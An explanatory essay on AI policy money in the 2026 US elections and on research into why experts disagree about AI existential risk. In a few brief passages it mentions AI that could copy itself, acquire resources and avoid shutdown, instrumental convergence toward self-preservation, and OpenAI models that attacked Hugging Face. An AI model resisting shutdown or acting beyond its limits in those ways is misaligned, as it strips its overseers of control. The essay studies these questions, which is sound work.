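By the end of June, two rival groups had spent at least $44 million on 40 House and Senate candidates in the 2026 elections, according to CNBC. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants a single national framework for AI. Public First Action, which Anthropic helped to fund, is friendlier to state laws.

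CNBC found that the two groups' policies overlap too much for this money to label candidates as for or against regulation. Both groups support some safeguards, including protections for children online, and Public First Action would accept a federal law that overrides state law if it were comprehensive enough. Leading the Future supports the final version of New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most advanced AI, but it also spent about $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, a state legislator who had pushed for a stronger version.

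Even the donors are hard to establish. CNBC reports that Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million and restricted it to educating the public about AI policy. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* says Anthropic supplied half of the group's $80 million. Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors, so outsiders can't easily resolve the discrepancy.

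Bores lost his Democratic primary for a seat in Manhattan to Micah Lasher, who also supports AI regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI argues that the attacks backfired and lifted Bores from single digits in the polls to within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has an interest in that conclusion because Encode AI campaigns for AI safety laws, and there is no way to know how Bores would have done without the $8 million.

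The groups' success rates are no better evidence. By early July, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, one had lost and two were still waiting. A group can achieve a high success rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, citing WIRED, reports that Leading the Future saved most of its money for likely winners and that most of its candidates in competitive races lost in November. One who lost was Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, who won 46.5 percent of the vote after receiving more than $2 million in support from the group's network.

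Those defeats don't show that AI money drives voters away, either. The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and that voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran. Graham might have lost by more without the money.

The same problem affects any attempt to connect money with votes in Congress. Suppose that 80 percent of the members whom Leading the Future supported later vote to override state AI laws, compared with 40 percent of the others. The group chose candidates who already wanted a national framework, so the gap could exist even if its money changed nobody's mind. Super PACs also can't legally coordinate their spending with candidates, who may not have wanted the help. A better test would use dated statements from before the spending to compare how often supported members and similar unsupported members later changed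 sides, though the result would be rough with only a few dozen candidates.

Money can also keep people quiet. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, told WIRED that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out on AI safety." A lawmaker who kept quiet to avoid being treated like Bores would have no statement to code and might never appear in the group's spending records. If many lawmakers reacted this way, fewer should be willing to sponsor AI bills after the attacks on Bores began. Brad Carson told CNBC in July that he was seeing more such bills, but he heads the rival group, Public First Action, and gave no figures.

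## Why informed people disagree

Selection effects can distort a count of opinions, but they don't explain why the opinions differ so much. In 2023, the middle 90 percent of AI researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power ran from 0 to 70 percent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Field contrasts two well-known computer scientists who are both familiar with the subject. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun puts it below 1 percent.

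### Different models of cause and effect

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of such disagreements in interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast. Language models did most of the work. DeepSeek and Claude carried out the main tasks separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers with the source text and settled on a final version. The procedure had six steps:

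1. The models summarized what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects, leaving out Fridman's side of the conversation. The episodes ran from April 2018 to March 2026.
2. They extracted each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, including premises the guest had left unstated. This produced 1,943 relevant conclusions.
3. They labeled each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, or a value judgment.
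4. They sorted the conclusions by topic and marked them as optimistic, neutral or pessimistic. On existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic.
5. They paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker and asked whether one person could hold both. Of the 9,182 pairs on existential risk, 7,526 failed this test.
6. They looked for the premises that clashed in each of those pairs, and separated "root" disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers resolved a root one.

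LeCun and Yampolskiy are one of the pairs. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for defenses to keep up, including personal AI assistants that block manipulative AI the way spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because the most complex software ever written would have to run for a century or more without a single bug. Both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about how gradually AI will improve, whether people could recover from a serious failure, and whether past success with countermeasures is evidence about a risk that allows no second chance.

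The table gives the results for all the contradictory pairs on existential risk. If guests disagreed about each kind of premise as often as they used it, the two columns would match.

| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgment | 16.6% | 11.1% |
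| Definition | 5.5% | 4.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements concern what AI will do or how it works, and only one in nine concerns values. The split between the top two rows is less certain, because "AI will develop dangerous goals" and "training gives AI dangerous goals" are nearly the same claim. The first version of *Why They Disagree*, from December 2025, didn't list forecasts as a separate kind of premise.

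The 7,526 pairs come from only 193 conclusions, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would. Koçak and colleagues allow for this, and forecasts still exceed their expected share by 11 to 19 percentage points. Two doctoral students checked the arguments extracted for 30 of the summaries and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. The percentages in the table also depend on how the models paired and classified the disagreements, which the students did not check.

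Values may also be harder to detect this way, because guests left more than 40 percent of their value judgments unstated and the models had to infer them. The method does seem able to find disagreements about values. On AI companions, these made up 33 percent of the disagreements, against an expected 26 percent, though there were too few conclusions to rule out chance. The more serious limit is that the study compares conclusions about risk, while a decision about a pause depends on how much to give up to avoid a small chance of extinction. Two people can disagree about that even if they agree that extinction would be terrible.

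### Eight weeks of argument

If people mainly disagree about how AI works, a long enough conversation might bring them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The year before, the institute had run a forecasting tournament with AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. The experts thought extinction from AI was much more likely than the superforecasters did. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't had time to absorb the arguments.

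The follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, recruited 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 skeptics, who spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. All figures in the table are medians except those in the first row.

| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine superforecasters, two experts | 11 experts |
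| Time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The skeptics' forecasts hardly changed. The concerned group's median fell by five points, but not all of that drop was due to the skeptics' arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

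Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the problem either. The project defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains, and the groups did not disagree about whether it would arrive this century. But the skeptics thought such AI would take centuries longer to displace humanity than the other group did, and they spread their expectation of harm over the whole millennium.

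Participants also looked for "cruxes," questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts most. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person at 25 percent who sees a 20 percent chance of some reassuring event. The forecast would drop to 6.2 percent if it happened and rise to 29.7 percent if it didn't:

0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25

The average must still be 25, because anyone who expected the news to lower their forecast should have lowered it already. The same rule applies to both sides, so each can expect to learn a great deal without expecting to end up agreeing.

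One of the questions most likely to bring the two sides closer was whether METR or a similar group would find AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Seven years of news about one of the most relevant questions they could find would therefore close about a twentieth of the gap. It would be worth asking the same 22 people again now, because skeptics had said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory, and OpenAI's models have since attacked Hugging Face.

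This preference for demonstrations was part of a wider difference in outlook. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Koçak and colleagues cite the collaboration to support their finding that the dispute isn't mainly moral. The collaboration does support this, but the podcast study has no category for a standard of evidence, which is neither a forecast nor a claim about cause and effect.

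The size of the gap also depends on how catastrophe was defined. The definition covered extinction and any collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. AI could take power from a large and prosperous human population without meeting this definition. In a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the project, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

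The project had only 11 people on each side, all chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how often ordinary experts change their minds. Other researchers who have worked with their opponents report somewhat more change in their beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent reported some change, 24 percent reported none and 41 percent gave complicated answers. These are self-reports, which are a less demanding test than comparing people's forecasts before and after.

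### Does knowing more make people worry more?

Field's 2025 survey suggests another explanation, that many skeptics don't know the safety research. Sixty-three percent of respondents said they had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI with almost any goal will tend to seek things like self-preservation, because they help with most goals. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight," meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off" misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of other respondents.

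Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with this research rather than disagreement with it. But people's views could also affect what they read. Those who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and those who consider the subject science fiction are unlikely to learn its vocabulary. The link is weak in any case, with a correlation of −0.23 between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated.

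Safety researchers could account for part of the link, since they know the terms and chose a career that suits worried people. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship that funded the survey. There were probably only seven safety researchers, because their average scores on all nine belief questions are multiples of one-seventh. Their average on the off-switch question is too low for any of them to have agreed with it.

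Suppose that 20 respondents knew the term "scalable oversight," including all seven safety researchers, and that three of the 20, none of them safety researchers, agreed about the off switch. That gives the reported 15 percent. Without the safety researchers, the share would be three out of 13, or 23 percent. That is still well below 41 percent, but one or two different answers from those 13 people could close most of the gap.

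A better test is to give people the arguments and see whether their beliefs change. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short readings, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. None had a clear effect on their beliefs, though five minutes of reading may be too little to change a professional's mind. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration are stronger evidence, because they studied the subject for a median of 80 hours and their estimates moved by 0.02 percentage points.

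At a Harvard lecture on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Kestin and Soares found no significant link between how much people had read beforehand and how worried they were when they arrived. Newcomers raised their estimates most, and after the lecture the people who knew more were somewhat less worried than the newcomers, the reverse of Field's pattern. The audience was self-selected, so this is a narrow test.

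These studies suggest that unfamiliarity can explain why some people hold weak or careless opinions about AI risk, but not why well-informed opponents still disagree. Even people who know the subject and share the concern disagree about policy. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 safety experts and asked what mistakes their own movement had made. Some said it had encouraged a race by supporting the leading AI companies, while others said it had campaigned for an unhelpful pause. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, so the sample lacked the group most likely to defend a halt.

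### Workplaces and interests

People also learn about AI from their colleagues. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, often because it would speed up all the others.

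The interviewers invited 182 people, found some of them by searching for papers on self-improving AI, and asked participants to recommend others. This favored people interested in the subject, so 20 out of 25 isn't an estimate of what AI researchers think.

The interviews are more useful for comparing workplaces. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change the field. So far, events have fit the company researchers' view better, judging by METR's November 2026 estimate of AI's contribution to Anthropic's research. But that contribution isn't yet an intelligence explosion, and the student's doubt was about a harder kind of work.

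Participants described very different attitudes toward self-improving AI where they worked. Company researchers discussed it regularly, and their leaders encouraged them to. One said that colleagues had repeatedly seen objections turn out to be false. A professor called skepticism part of academic culture, and a doctoral student said that people who raise such ideas risk looking like crackpots. A company researcher said that academics could lose funding for discussing such ideas, but that account is secondhand.

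The simplest financial explanation for the disagreement, that people's opinions follow their salaries, fits the interviews poorly. Skeptical participants pointed out that companies gain from exaggerating because they have to impress investors who expect rapid progress. But companies also suffer when legislators consider that progress dangerous, so if salaries determined opinions, company researchers should be excited about automated research and relaxed about the risks. In the interviews, the people who expressed little concern were largely academics. Participants were also anonymous, so exaggerating would have done little for their employers.

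Self-selection explains the pattern better. Participants at the companies said "deep believers" often leave universities to join them. Suppose that 30 of 100 academics expect AI to automate its own development, and 20 of those 30 take jobs at AI companies. The share of academics who expect this falls from 30 percent to 12.5 percent (10 out of 80), although nobody has changed their mind.

Financial interest may also play a part alongside self-selection, though it may affect what people do about a danger more than whether they see it. Someone who joins a company because they take superintelligence seriously will soon have a salary, shares and friends that make "we should build it carefully" a more comfortable position than "we should stop." This could help explain why company heads who warn of catastrophe keep building. Academics have interests too, since a reputation for sound judgment helps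 them get jobs and grants.

Interviewing the same people before and after they change jobs would separate the two explanations. The closest the study comes to this is its four former company researchers, who had mixed views on how clear the path was. Four people are too few to support a conclusion, and former employees may still own shares or may have left because they disagreed with their colleagues. The contrast may also be specific to the leading companies. In Field's earlier survey, people working in industry were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, though the industry average probably comes from only about 14 people.

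### The same risk, opposite policies

Even people who share a workplace and make the same forecasts could disagree about what to do. In the podcast study, Altman and Ray Dalio, the founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, both expect AI to eliminate jobs. Altman concludes that the change will make society richer and is no cause for concern. Dalio thinks it will be beneficial on average but wants governments to treat it as an emergency and make a serious plan.

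Koçak and colleagues trace this to four root disagreements. Two are about cause and effect, and evidence could settle them: whether the gains will go to a few people, and whether displaced workers will recover without help. The other two are about values: whether the benefits are worth the damage to social stability, and whether a change that helps people on average still calls for urgent action for those it hurts. Altman and Dalio could therefore agree on every number in a forecast of wages and employment and still disagree about the plan.

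The same thing can happen with extinction. Let p be the chance that superintelligence would be catastrophic, c the cost of that catastrophe, and b the benefit the world would lose by banning a superintelligence that would have been safe. If a ban would work, it is worthwhile when

p × c > (1 − p) × b, or p > b / (b + c)

Someone who considers the catastrophe nine times as bad as the lost benefit would support a ban if the risk were above 10 percent, while someone who considers it 99 times as bad would support one above 1 percent. If both put the risk at 5 percent, the first would oppose a ban and the second would support it. Further research on AI's dangers could resolve their disagreement only by changing that estimate.

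People with different forecasts can also favor the same policy. One skeptic in the adversarial collaboration saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of most of humanity dying, since "both forecasts easily cross the threshold." A collector who sorted the participants by P(doom) would put this skeptic on the opposite side from people who might want the same laws.

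People may also disagree about what to assume when the evidence is incomplete. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a six-sided die. One side definitely has a star, and three others might. One in six is a reasonable answer if the question is how confident to be that a star will come up, and four in six is reasonable if the question is how plausible it is that one could. People who want critics to prove that superintelligence is dangerous are asking something like the first question, and people who want developers to prove that it is safe are asking something like the second. Two people, one from each group, would therefore act differently on the same die even if both take precautions only when the odds are better than even.
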